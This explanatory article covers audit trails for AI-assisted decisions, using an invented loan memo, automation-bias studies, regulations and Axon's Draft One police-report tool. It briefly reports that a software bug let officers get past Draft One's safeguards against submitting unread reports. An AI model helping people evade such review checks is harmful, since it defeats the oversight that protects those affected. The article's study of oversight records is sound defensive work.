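# Audit trails for AI-assisted decisions: recording how reviewers challenge an AI's analysis as the work is done

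## What counts as evidence that a reviewer challenged an AI's work

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider follow who did what to a piece of work, and when. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in two ways. In the narrow sense, the trail shows who entered a computer system and what operations they performed there. In the wide sense, it is a chronological record complete enough for someone to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from start to finish. The difference matters when software writes the first draft. A bank's log may show that a manager opened a file at 10:02 and pressed "approve" at 10:20. That satisfies the narrow sense, but it doesn't show an outsider what the manager did in those eighteen minutes.

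An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes while relying on an AI system's analysis, draft or recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes four easily confused steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. With a loan, the estimate that a borrower can meet the payments is the prediction, "approve" is the recommendation, the lender's yes is the decision, and the transfer of the money is the execution. In the cases considered here, the AI system supplies the prediction and the recommendation, and a person is responsible for the decision.

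A reviewer is someone who must examine the AI's output before anyone uses it and who has the power to change or reject it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this power "override authority" and defines it as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that this right is of little use unless the reviewer also understands enough to see when to use it. They warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but doesn't give them the means to do so.

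A reviewer challenges an AI's output by examining it critically while the review could still change it, whether or not it does. Checking every figure in a draft and finding no errors is as much a challenge as rejecting the draft. Even a careful reading of a payment memo doesn't count if the payment has already been made.

### An invented loan case

In this invented example, a business asks a lender for £400,000. The lender will base its decision on a 1,200-word credit memo, drafted by an AI system, that recommends approval. The memo lists cash of £480,000 and yearly debt payments of £300,000. This gives a cover ratio of 1.6, meaning £1.60 in cash for each £1 due. The lender's minimum is 1.25, so the loan appears to meet the requirement comfortably.

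The reviewer finds that the cash figure predates an acquisition. The correct figure is £330,000, which lowers the ratio to 1.1. The business would need £375,000 to reach the minimum, so it is £45,000 short. The reviewer changes 12 words, including "approve" to "decline".

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing twelve words in a 1,200-word memo alters one per cent of the text, whether the change is important or only replaces a dozen adjectives with better ones.

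Using a stale cash figure is an ordinary mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted errors of the kinds that language models had made on the same task. Participants caught 82% of garbled digits, about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category in the table, and 31% of errors that only someone who understood the reporting rules could see. These were crowdworkers with the right table in front of them, so the percentages do not carry over to credit analysts. Still, the ordering suggests that errors are harder to catch when spotting them takes knowledge of the subject. A stale cash figure is a real number in the wrong place, and to spot it the reviewer also has to know that an acquisition changes what the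 figure can be used for.

### Four reviews behind one signature

A reviewer's name and date at the foot of a credit memo are not enough to tell what the reviewer did. The reviewer may have signed the memo without reading it, read it and agreed, corrected the wording but left the recommendation alone, or replaced the conclusion, as in the loan case.

The AI draft is the output as the reviewer first received it. An unchanged approval is a sign-off with no edits, whether the reviewer spent an hour on the file or never opened it. An override is any change the reviewer makes to the AI draft. A refining override keeps the draft's conclusion, while a substituting override replaces it with a different one.

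Reviewers also read with very different degrees of care. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, one page of figures from three companies' filings. The first checks the brief against the filings and corrects two wrong figures, which takes thirty-four minutes. The second only reads it through, is satisfied, and takes six. Lijo, whose subject is how to measure the time that AI saves, argues that the second analyst hasn't saved any time yet, because the two errors are still in the brief and somebody else will have to find them. Only the first analyst did anything that should count as challenge, but both briefs would go out with a name and a date on them, and the second analyst could truthfully say that they had read the document and agreed with it.

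Even the substituting override is visible only to someone who has the AI draft. In the loan case, an outsider who has only the signed memo sees a cover ratio of 1.1 and the word "decline". They cannot tell whether the reviewer caught a serious mistake or the AI got the ratio right and the reviewer approved it without scrutiny, so the best and worst of the four reviews can produce the same memo.

A record of approval shows who accepted responsibility and from what date, but it is not by itself evidence that anyone challenged the work. A record supports that claim only to the extent that it would probably have looked different if nobody had challenged the work. Where the workflow requires a signature before a memo can move on, the signature appears whether the review was careful or absent, so it should not change an outsider's estimate of the likelihood of a challenge.

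*LAAF* separates ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. Its literature survey finds repeated warnings that review slides from substantive to ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently enough. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of deployed AI, and describes organisations that keep human oversight in name but lose the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common this is.

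*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring that oversight exists does not prove it, and that anyone who wants to verify it should look at how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, what reasons they give and how long they take. It also cautions that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight. That seems right. In the loan case, a reviewer who edited the wording of every memo but never opened the accounts would have had a correction rate of 100% and would still have approved the loan.

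### Why nobody should presume that the reviewer checked

A competent professional's signature on a document is not reliable evidence that they checked it, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The idea comes from aviation research, according to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, and studies of clinical decision software later found the same tendency. It leads people to miss problems that the system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each worked through six written cases. All had 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT,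 and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors received sound recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and scored 73.3%. The model, GPT-4o, is old by now, but that hardly affects the result, because the trial measured how doctors handle bad advice and the researchers put the errors in by hand.

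Reviewers do not always defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

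A third experiment suggests that reviewers are more likely to give up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one when the AI's citations seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations, then answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 2 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in 15 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own judgement of the citations determined the groups, so this is only an association. It still bears directly on a memo like the invented one, because a reviewer who traced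 the £480,000 back to the older accounts would find that exact figure there and might well sign in good faith.

An outsider needs a record of the particular case to tell whether a reviewer checked the AI's work. They can't assume that the reviewer checked it because of their professional standing, or that the reviewer failed to because automation bias exists.

### What an outsider would want to see a year later

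The business in the loan case might complain a year after the refusal, or an examiner might pick the file at random. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* describes such an inquiry as starting with a request for the record of one case: what the workflow received, what it produced, who reviewed it, what changed afterwards and what system was running at the time. Six items would be enough to show whether the reviewer challenged the AI's work. Most organisations would search their email for these items and find only some of them.

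| What the outsider wants | In the invented loan case | In a typical email thread |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | The memo as the AI produced it, with a ratio of 1.6 and "approve" | Sometimes, as an attachment, with nothing to mark it as the untouched output |
| The sources | The accounts behind the £480,000 and those behind the £330,000 | Rarely; a link may by now open a newer file |
| The change | The 12 words, before and after | Only if both versions went round, so that someone can compare them |
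| The reason | The cash figure predates an acquisition, and the corrected ratio is below 1.25 | Sometimes, in a line; often the explanation went by phone |
| The person | The reviewer, and their authority to decline | The sender's name, seldom their authority |
| The time | When the reviewer received the draft and when they changed it | When each message went out, which may be hours or days after the review |

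With luck, a thread in the loan case might contain two messages, one with the AI's memo attached and a reply that reads "Revised version attached, I think we have to decline." Someone could compare the attachments, recover the 12 words and see that £480,000 had become £330,000. But they would not learn about the acquisition, so they could not tell whether the reviewer had corrected the analysis or changed the numbers to justify a refusal they already had in mind.

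Reconstruction means assembling the evidence afterwards from emails, notes, file versions and interviews. (NIST's definition uses the word in a more favourable sense, for reading events from a trail that already exists.) An article in The Regulatory Review shows how reconstruction can fail, using a hypothetical inquiry into why a firm's AI tool gave a customer's complaint low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record linking the complaint to the tool's output, any human review and the final routing. According to the article, the inquiry then relies on "inference and narrative rather than evidence".

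The alternative is capture, which means the system records the evidence automatically as reviewers work in it. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to log some events automatically. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system that helps researchers draft scientific manuscripts, shows how capture can work in ordinary writing. In each round of drafting, it logs the section concerned, the inputs available, the information still missing, the changes to the draft, the citations and the manuscript owner's decisions, so nobody has to remember a year later why a claim was kept or removed.

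Recording a review as it happens does not make a weak review strong. A system that stores only a click on "approve" has recorded the equivalent of a signature with a more exact time. Software can automatically record five of the six items: the draft, the sources the AI used, the change, the reviewer's login and the time. It cannot determine the reason for the change, for example that the reviewer declined the loan because of an acquisition. The reviewer has to write that down, ideally while they still have both sets of accounts open.

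## Deciding what the record must prove, and for which decisions

Writing down reasons takes reviewers' time, so before an organisation builds an audit trail, it should decide what its records must prove and which decisions justify the effort. It can start by listing who is likely to ask for proof. A bank examiner wants to know whether human review works as a safeguard in general, while a business that has just been refused a loan wants to know only about its own file.

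| Who asks | What they want to know | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Can reviewers overrule the AI, and do they? | Reviewer's role and authority, caseload, outcome of each review |
| An auditor | Could a stranger follow the work from source to conclusion? | Sources with their versions, who did and who reviewed the work, dates |
| A court | Is this what the reviewer saw and did at the time? | Untouched AI draft, time of each entry, any later additions |
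| The person affected | Why did this happen to me, and did a person consider it? | The reason, the facts behind it, what the reviewer weighed |
| The organisation itself | Where does the AI go wrong, and who notices? | AI system's version, type of error, whether the conclusion changed |

A reviewer's caseload and the rate at which reviewers overrule the AI describe the whole workflow, not a single case, so someone has to collect them separately from the case files. Courts and affected people ask about one case, and there the timing of an entry can matter as much as its content. A reason the reviewer wrote before anyone complained is better evidence than the same reason written afterwards, when the organisation already knows what it has to defend.

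### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its record-keeping duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The postponement took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Steptoe, reports that it covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the articles on logging, human oversight and log retention. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

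*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it runs in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a format or specific fields. However, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd, the Act requires logs to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

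Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and financial firms must keep them with the records they already hold under financial services law. Suppliers have the same six-month minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The Act does not expressly require a record of when people overrule the system.

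Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, turned these articles into a list of typical compliance gaps. They look for log entries that link to the version of the AI system and give its identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. They call these fields mandatory, which goes further than the wording of Article 12, but none of the fields would hold a reviewer's edit or the reason for it. A lender with such a log could show that the AI in the invented loan case recommended approval and who was using the system, but not why the memo ended in "decline". If the lender deleted the log after six months, it could show none of this when the business complained a year later.

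### Rules that reach changes and reasons

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects more. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists ways to meet its expectations, including a log of when and why reviewers override AI decisions. It also calls for a record of what reviewers did to challenge or override the system, and what they considered before deciding. Because this record covers challenges as well as overrides, it applies even when a reviewer checks every figure and changes nothing.

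The ICO wants these records because it cares whether human review is meaningful. Under UK law, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. When such a decision significantly affects someone, that person can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation whose reviewers click "approve" without looking may therefore believe that people are making its decisions when the law treats them as solely automated. The ICO attributes a lack of meaningful review to automation bias and outputs that reviewers can't interpret. It wants reviewers to have manageable caseloads, independence and influence over senior decisions, and it lists mystery shopping of reviewers as an option. The toolkit is guidance, and it still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act has replaced with four new articles.

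Auditors of company accounts have long had to document how they review one another's work. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the file to show who did the work and when they finished it, and who reviewed it, when and to what extent. AS 1215, the equivalent from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, also requires the names and dates. Under both standards, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did and concluded. The file must also record significant professional judgements, which means it includes at least some of the team's reasons.

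AI exposes a gap in this tradition. The guidance attached to ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. That is sensible for a colleague's half-finished page, but a firm that discards an AI draft loses the only record that would show what the reviewer changed. For police reports, California's SB 524 instead requires officers' agencies to keep the first AI-written draft.

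Drug manufacturers face much stricter rules on changing records. In the US, 21 CFR Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when operators create, modify or delete electronic records, and a change may not obscure the earlier entry. An electronic signature must include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. Part 11 doesn't require a reason for a change, but Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice requires one whenever someone changes or deletes data that matter for quality. Annex 11 lets manufacturers decide from a risk assessment whether to build in an automatic trail. US production rules also require staff to document each step as they perform it.

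In July 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a further draft annex, Annex 22, which covers AI. The draft would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing uses. It would also require records of the human part of the process when a person makes the decision with help from a model that the manufacturer has tested less thoroughly.

### Effective challenge in US banking

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Challengers needed an incentive to look for faults, the technical competence to find them and enough influence to get others to act on them. A bank could demonstrate that influence by pointing to cases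 where validation had changed a model or its use.

This kind of challenge concerns the model, whereas the reviewer in the loan case challenges one output. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides of individual outputs as evidence about the model. They accepted that users would sometimes ignore, alter or reverse an output, and told banks to evaluate the reasons and track how the overrides performed. If overrides were frequent, or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. A lender can use reviewers' reasons in the same way. If several of them write "cash figure predates an acquisition" in one month, someone should check how the AI selects accounts. With written drafts, though, small wording changes inflate the override rate, so the lender should track the share of substituting overrides instead.

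The regulators also warned that people who use a model's results are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. A manager with a lending target would have had little incentive to question a cover ratio of 1.6. An outsider would want the record to show whom the reviewer reported to, as well as the reviewer's name.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 text. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still ties effective challenge to expertise, independence and organisational standing. It has no passage on overrides, and its paragraph on documentation only describes the benefits. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism,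 although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

They also excluded from the guidance generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the technology is new and changing fast. If the lender in the loan case were a US bank, the guidance would not cover the memo, because a generative system wrote it and the new definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic such as the cover ratio. The bank would still have to choose its own controls, since the Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a bank's risk management to cover what the guidance leaves out. But the bank would no longer find in the guidance an explicit expectation that somebody evaluates the reasons for overrides.

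The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, but it also extends to credit decisions. It has components on human oversight, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes.

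In a footnote, the OCC (2026) discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". That may be enough for a footnote, but in a credit file the same sentence would show only that someone approved the content, not who did so, when, what they edited or why.

Banks can expect examiners to ask about AI even where no rule binds them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

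The rules and guidance differ most over changes and reasons:

| Rule or guidance | Use of the system | Changes | Reasons | Review or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes | Not expressly | No | Only for remote biometric identification |
| ICO toolkit | Not specified | Overrides | Yes | Yes, with what the reviewer considered |
| ISA 230 and AS 1215 | No specific rule on AI | Mainly after the file closes | For significant judgements | Who and when; ISA 230 adds the extent |
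| 21 CFR Part 11 | Operators' entries | Yes | No | Name, time and meaning of signature |
| EU Annex 11 | Not specified | Yes, depending on risk | Yes, for changed or deleted data | Time and date of electronic signature |
| EU Annex 22, 2025 draft | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Records of human review in some cases |
| US bank guidance, 2011 (withdrawn) | Model's performance | Overrides | Yes | Documentation of validation |
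| US bank guidance, 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | General documentation, generative AI excluded |

### Doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial officials question how much it protects an organisation to have a human in the loop, a person who must approve the AI's output before it takes effect. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important.

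There is a good case for that view. The experiments on automation bias found that reviewers miss errors even when they have the right material. A heavy workload makes this worse. A reviewer with forty memos to check in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, which is hardly enough to trace a cash figure through two sets of accounts. Adding that reviewer would satisfy a policy requiring human review and give the organisation someone to blame. A person with overall accountability can cut the caseload, train the reviewers or switch the system off.

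Holding one executive accountable for the whole workflow is less useful to a business that wants to know why it lost its loan, because an executive who answers for thousands of decisions a year probably never saw the memo. Doubts about human review are therefore a reason to keep a record of the workflow as well as the case files. This record should name the accountable person and show which decisions they allowed the AI to draft, how many cases each reviewer had, how often reviewers replaced the AI's conclusion, and what the accountable person did about it. Suppose the invented lender later found that the AI had used out-of-date accounts in thirty memos and that reviewers had caught four. The four overrides would be evidence that reviewers challenged the AI in those cases. To judge the safeguard as a whole, an examiner would also want to know when someone in charge learned about the other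 twenty-six.

### Full, sampled and minimal records

The 2026 bank guidance scales its advice to a model's materiality, which combines how much the bank's decisions depend on the model with the model's purpose. For AI agents, the OCC suggests focusing on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight more than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

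That example could mislead someone deciding what to record. The lender in the loan case should classify the decision that the AI's draft feeds into, by asking how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone could undo it in time. Being able to reverse an error makes little difference if nobody is likely to notice it. The AI only drafts, so classifying it by what the software can do might put it near the bottom, but its draft determines whether £400,000 leaves the bank unless somebody objects.

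| Level of record | Decisions | Invented example | What the organisation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Serious harm, harm that nobody can undo in time, or a decision that someone may contest | A £400,000 business loan | Draft, sources, changes, reasons, reviewer and times in every case, plus a note of the checks if nothing changed |
| Sampled | Moderate harm that someone would notice and could correct | Charging a supplier's invoice to a budget | Draft, changes, reviewer and times in every case; reasons for every changed conclusion and for a random sample of the rest |
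| Minimal | Slight harm, easy to correct | A summary of an internal meeting | Final text, approver, time and AI system version |

Sampling saves time. If reviewers handle 2,000 invoices a month and need three minutes to write down their reasons for each, documenting every invoice takes 100 hours, while documenting a 5% sample takes five. But if an auditor later picks a random invoice whose conclusion the reviewer left unchanged, there is a 95% chance that the file contains no written reason. A sample is good evidence of how reviewers generally work but poor evidence about any particular case, so decisions that someone may contest belong in the full group even when the sums are small.

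The organisation should set the level before the review begins. If it depended on what the reviewer did, an override would produce a full record and an unchanged approval a minimal one. A reviewer who missed the stale cash figure would then leave a minimal record when an outsider most needed to know what they had checked. The system should also draw its sample after the reviewer signs off, because reviewers who know in advance which files will be sampled are likely to take more care over those. It should then ask for the reviewer's reasons straight away.

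The invented loan needs a full record whether the lender approves or refuses it. Had the lender approved it, a business that fell short of the minimum would have received money that the lender could not simply take back once it was spent. A refusal can also be hard to reverse, because by the time the lender reconsiders, the business may have lost whatever it wanted the money for. Wrongful refusals are hard to notice too, because the lender seldom finds out how a rejected borrower would have performed.

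The law provides little support for this conclusion. The AI Act's credit category covers natural persons, and the UK's rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so neither would normally help a company that had applied for a loan. The lender has to decide for itself what to record, within the limits that privacy and employment law place on recording its reviewers. It should keep the file for as long as someone could bring a claim. In England that is usually six years for contract and negligence claims, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

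## Saving the AI's draft and recording what the reviewer changed

Draft One drafts police reports from officers' body-camera audio. Axon, the US company that sells it, uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed gaps for details that nobody said aloud. The officer corrects the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, then submits it in Axon's records system or copies it into another supplier's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, investigated the program in 2025 and found that the AI's draft disappeared once the officer closed the window, so the police department kept the finished report but had no draft to compare it with.

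An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", and that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and attorneys' offices. Disclosure means handing over evidence to the other side in a court case, which they can't do with a draft that wasn't saved.

Another Axon manager defended the practice by pointing out that an officer who types a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every version. The argument has some merit, since the guidance attached to ISA 230 also lets company auditors discard superseded drafts. EFF objects that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and the officer. Suppose a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture. If the officer typed the whole report, that claim comes from the officer, however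 many drafts there were. But if Draft One wrote the first version, a court would want to know whether the officer saw the gesture and added it, or the software inferred it from the audio and the officer left it in.

Some departments couldn't tell EFF which reports the AI had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure line in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". The department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a journalist's request until Axon, which tracked the reports internally, exported the data. Even a complete list would not have shown how often officers corrected the AI or what they corrected.

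Axon's *FAQ* on a product-improvement programme shows that comparing the AI draft with the submitted report was technically possible. A language model compares the two, removes personal details and writes a summary of the edits, which Axon may keep for up to seven years. Axon wanted to learn how accurate its drafts were. A summary such as "addition of evidence", without names, may help an engineer improve the product, but it wouldn't help a court find out who wrote a particular sentence.

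### California's first-draft rule

California became the second state, after Utah, to require police to disclose their use of AI in reports when its governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports spur states regulate emerging practice*. The law, *Penal Code section 13663*, requires an agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It defines that draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

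Summaries of the law differ on this point. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's note, tells public agencies to keep all drafts and to have an audit trail that identifies who made edits, but the statute requires neither. The firm may have worked from an earlier version, because legislators amended the bill before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis written for a July 2025 hearing, covers a version amended on 25 June.

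The enacted rule preserves the AI's first version and the signed report, so anyone who has both can work out what changed between them. EFF supported the law because judges, defence lawyers and auditors could then see which parts the officer had written. But if a sergeant also edited the report, the two texts wouldn't show whether the officer or the sergeant made a given change, or why.

Axon has since added a setting that keeps the first draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes the setting as off by default, so that the software doesn't start storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. When a department switches it on, Axon saves the unedited draft but none of the edited versions. The log also gains entries for anyone who downloads or deletes a draft or changes the setting.

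A Californian department therefore has to switch the setting on and check when the software deletes drafts. One option deletes a draft together with the camera footage it was based on. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than footage to leave that option off. In Axon Records, the company's own records system, redacting the narrative of a partly sealed report deletes the whole original draft, so a department that wants to keep the draft must download it first.

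Even with retention on, the saved draft can mislead. Before accepting a draft, the officer can ask for a shorter or longer one, or add details by typing or speaking. Axon doesn't store these additions, and the log shows only that the officer supplied some. If the officer typed "he made a threatening gesture" into the notes, the sentence would appear in the saved draft as though the AI had written it. An outsider who compared the draft with the final report would see no edit to that sentence and might conclude that the officer had accepted the AI's guess. The guide is also unclear about which version the software keeps when an officer has asked for several.

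### Capturing the change step by step

A lender that builds its own workflow can avoid these gaps. The system should freeze the AI draft, keep the editing in one place, compute a diff (a list of the differences between two document versions) when the reviewer signs, and release the decision only after saving the record.

Freezing a draft means saving an uneditable copy when the reviewer receives it and giving the reviewer a second copy to work on. The system should also save the version of the AI model, the prompt (the instructions the model received) and the sources. In the invented loan case, the sources include the accounts behind the £480,000. The lender should save the accounts themselves, because a link may lead to a newer file a year later. Without the accounts, an outsider could see that the reviewer had replaced the figure but couldn't check where it came from. The prompt helps to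 explain the error. If it named the old accounts, the error came from the lender's instructions, and switching to a better model wouldn't help.

The system has to save every version the AI produces, together with the instruction that led to it, because a reviewer may correct a memo by asking the AI to redraft it. Suppose the reviewer in the loan case had typed "use the accounts from after the acquisition" instead of correcting the memo by hand. The AI returned a new memo with a ratio of 1.1 and the word "decline", and the reviewer signed it without editing it. If the system had saved only the new memo, the file would show that the reviewer approved the AI's memo unchanged, with no trace of the correction that decided the case. The AI's changes would appear in the diff as the reviewer's if the system had saved only the first memo.

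Edits are easiest to record when reviewers never have to leave the system. Jones, Bourke and colleagues (2025), in *AI implementation 03*, describe how their Australian law firm, Clayton Utz, had five working days for a first review of 34,000 documents in a court case. An AI tool assessed them all in under five hours. Lawyers then checked the documents it had marked as relevant or borderline, with its reasons displayed beside each one. The review platform recorded both the AI's and the lawyers' decisions in real time and attached them to the documents. This is a firm's account of its own success, and relevance decisions are much simpler to record than changes to a memo. The firm also kept the results of testing its prompts against human review in a separate spreadsheet, so the platform did not hold all the evidence.

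When a reviewer copies a draft into another program, the original software can't record any changes made there. Departments that use Draft One with another supplier's records system still work this way. The officer edits the draft in a browser tab, the only place where the software holds the edited text, and then copies it to the clipboard. Officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before Axon's software prompts them to sign the statement that they have reviewed it.

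The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose the reviewer pastes the memo into a word processor, corrects the cash figure and the ratio, and emails the file to a manager, who changes "approve" to "decline". The reviewer pastes the result back and signs. The diff would be accurate, but the system would attribute every change to the reviewer, including the decision to refuse the loan. If people must use another program, the system should save a version each time the file leaves and returns, and note who had it in between. If it's unclear who made a change, the system should leave the author blank rather than guess.

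Diff software typically finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both versions, allowing for gaps, and lists everything else as deleted or inserted. A replaced word is a deletion and an insertion in the same place. For the invented loan memo, the list might come down to this:

| AI draft | Signed memo | Number of places |
|---|---|---|
| £480,000 | £330,000 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 4 |
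| above | below | 2 |
| approve | decline | 2 |
| comfortable | insufficient | 1 |

That makes 12 words. The reviewer discovered only that the cash figure was wrong, and the other nine replacements resulted from that. The software can't distinguish the original correction from the rest, so it lists them all the same way.

Because the software compares two saved texts, the reviewer doesn't have to remember to turn on tracked changes. But the diff shows only the net result. If the reviewer changed "approve" to "decline" on Monday and changed it back on Tuesday, a diff computed at sign-off would be empty. Saving a version whenever someone closes the memo or passes it on would record both changes without logging every keystroke.

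The last step is to release a decision only after its record has been saved. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes that a system save a change of status and its log entry as a single operation, so that neither can exist without the other. At the lender, the memo would become "signed" only if the system had also saved the draft, the diff and the reviewer's name. If the storage failed, the memo would stay unsigned and no letter would go out. A system that releases the letter before writing the record will eventually produce a decision with no record, probably when other things are failing too.

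Blocks like this need testing. EFF found that Axon had told the police in Frederick about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get round Draft One's safeguards against submitting unread reports. The log should also include failed attempts. A department can stop Draft One from drafting reports on certain kinds of incident, and the log records the incident type with each request, so a supervisor can see whether an officer was refused, changed the incident type and tried again.

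### What an override record contains

CHAP is a proposed common format for recording work that people and AI systems do together. Its three authors work for Brightbeam AI, which also publishes the software that implements it. They call version 0.2 (June 2026) a working draft and advise anyone who needs a stable format to wait for version 1.0. They also say the format still needs trials across different sectors and kinds of task. CHAP is useful here mainly for its unusually complete list of what to save when a reviewer changes an AI's output.

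| Field | What it holds | In the invented loan case |
|---|---|---|
| `id` and `task_id` | Identifiers for the override and for the piece of work | The override's number and the loan application's number |
| `reviewer` | Who made the change | The reviewer's login |
| `based_on_artefact` | What the reviewer changed, with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file | The AI's memo and its fingerprint |
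| `logical_id` | An identifier that stays the same through every version | The credit memo for this application |
| `intent_preserved` | Whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision | False |
| `diff` | Each change and its place in the document | The 12 replaced words |
| `result` | The full text after the changes | The signed memo |
| `rationale` | The reviewer's reason | The cash figure predates an acquisition |
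| `tags` | Short labels that make overrides easy to count | "Stale accounts" |
| `policy_refs` | The rules that the reviewer applied | The minimum cover ratio of 1.25 |
| `ts` | The time of the override | The date and time of the change |

The hash identifies one exact version of the memo, so changing even a comma would produce a different hash. The logical identifier stays the same across all versions of the memo. A lender needs both to tell whether a memo is the one the manager approved last week or a later version of it.

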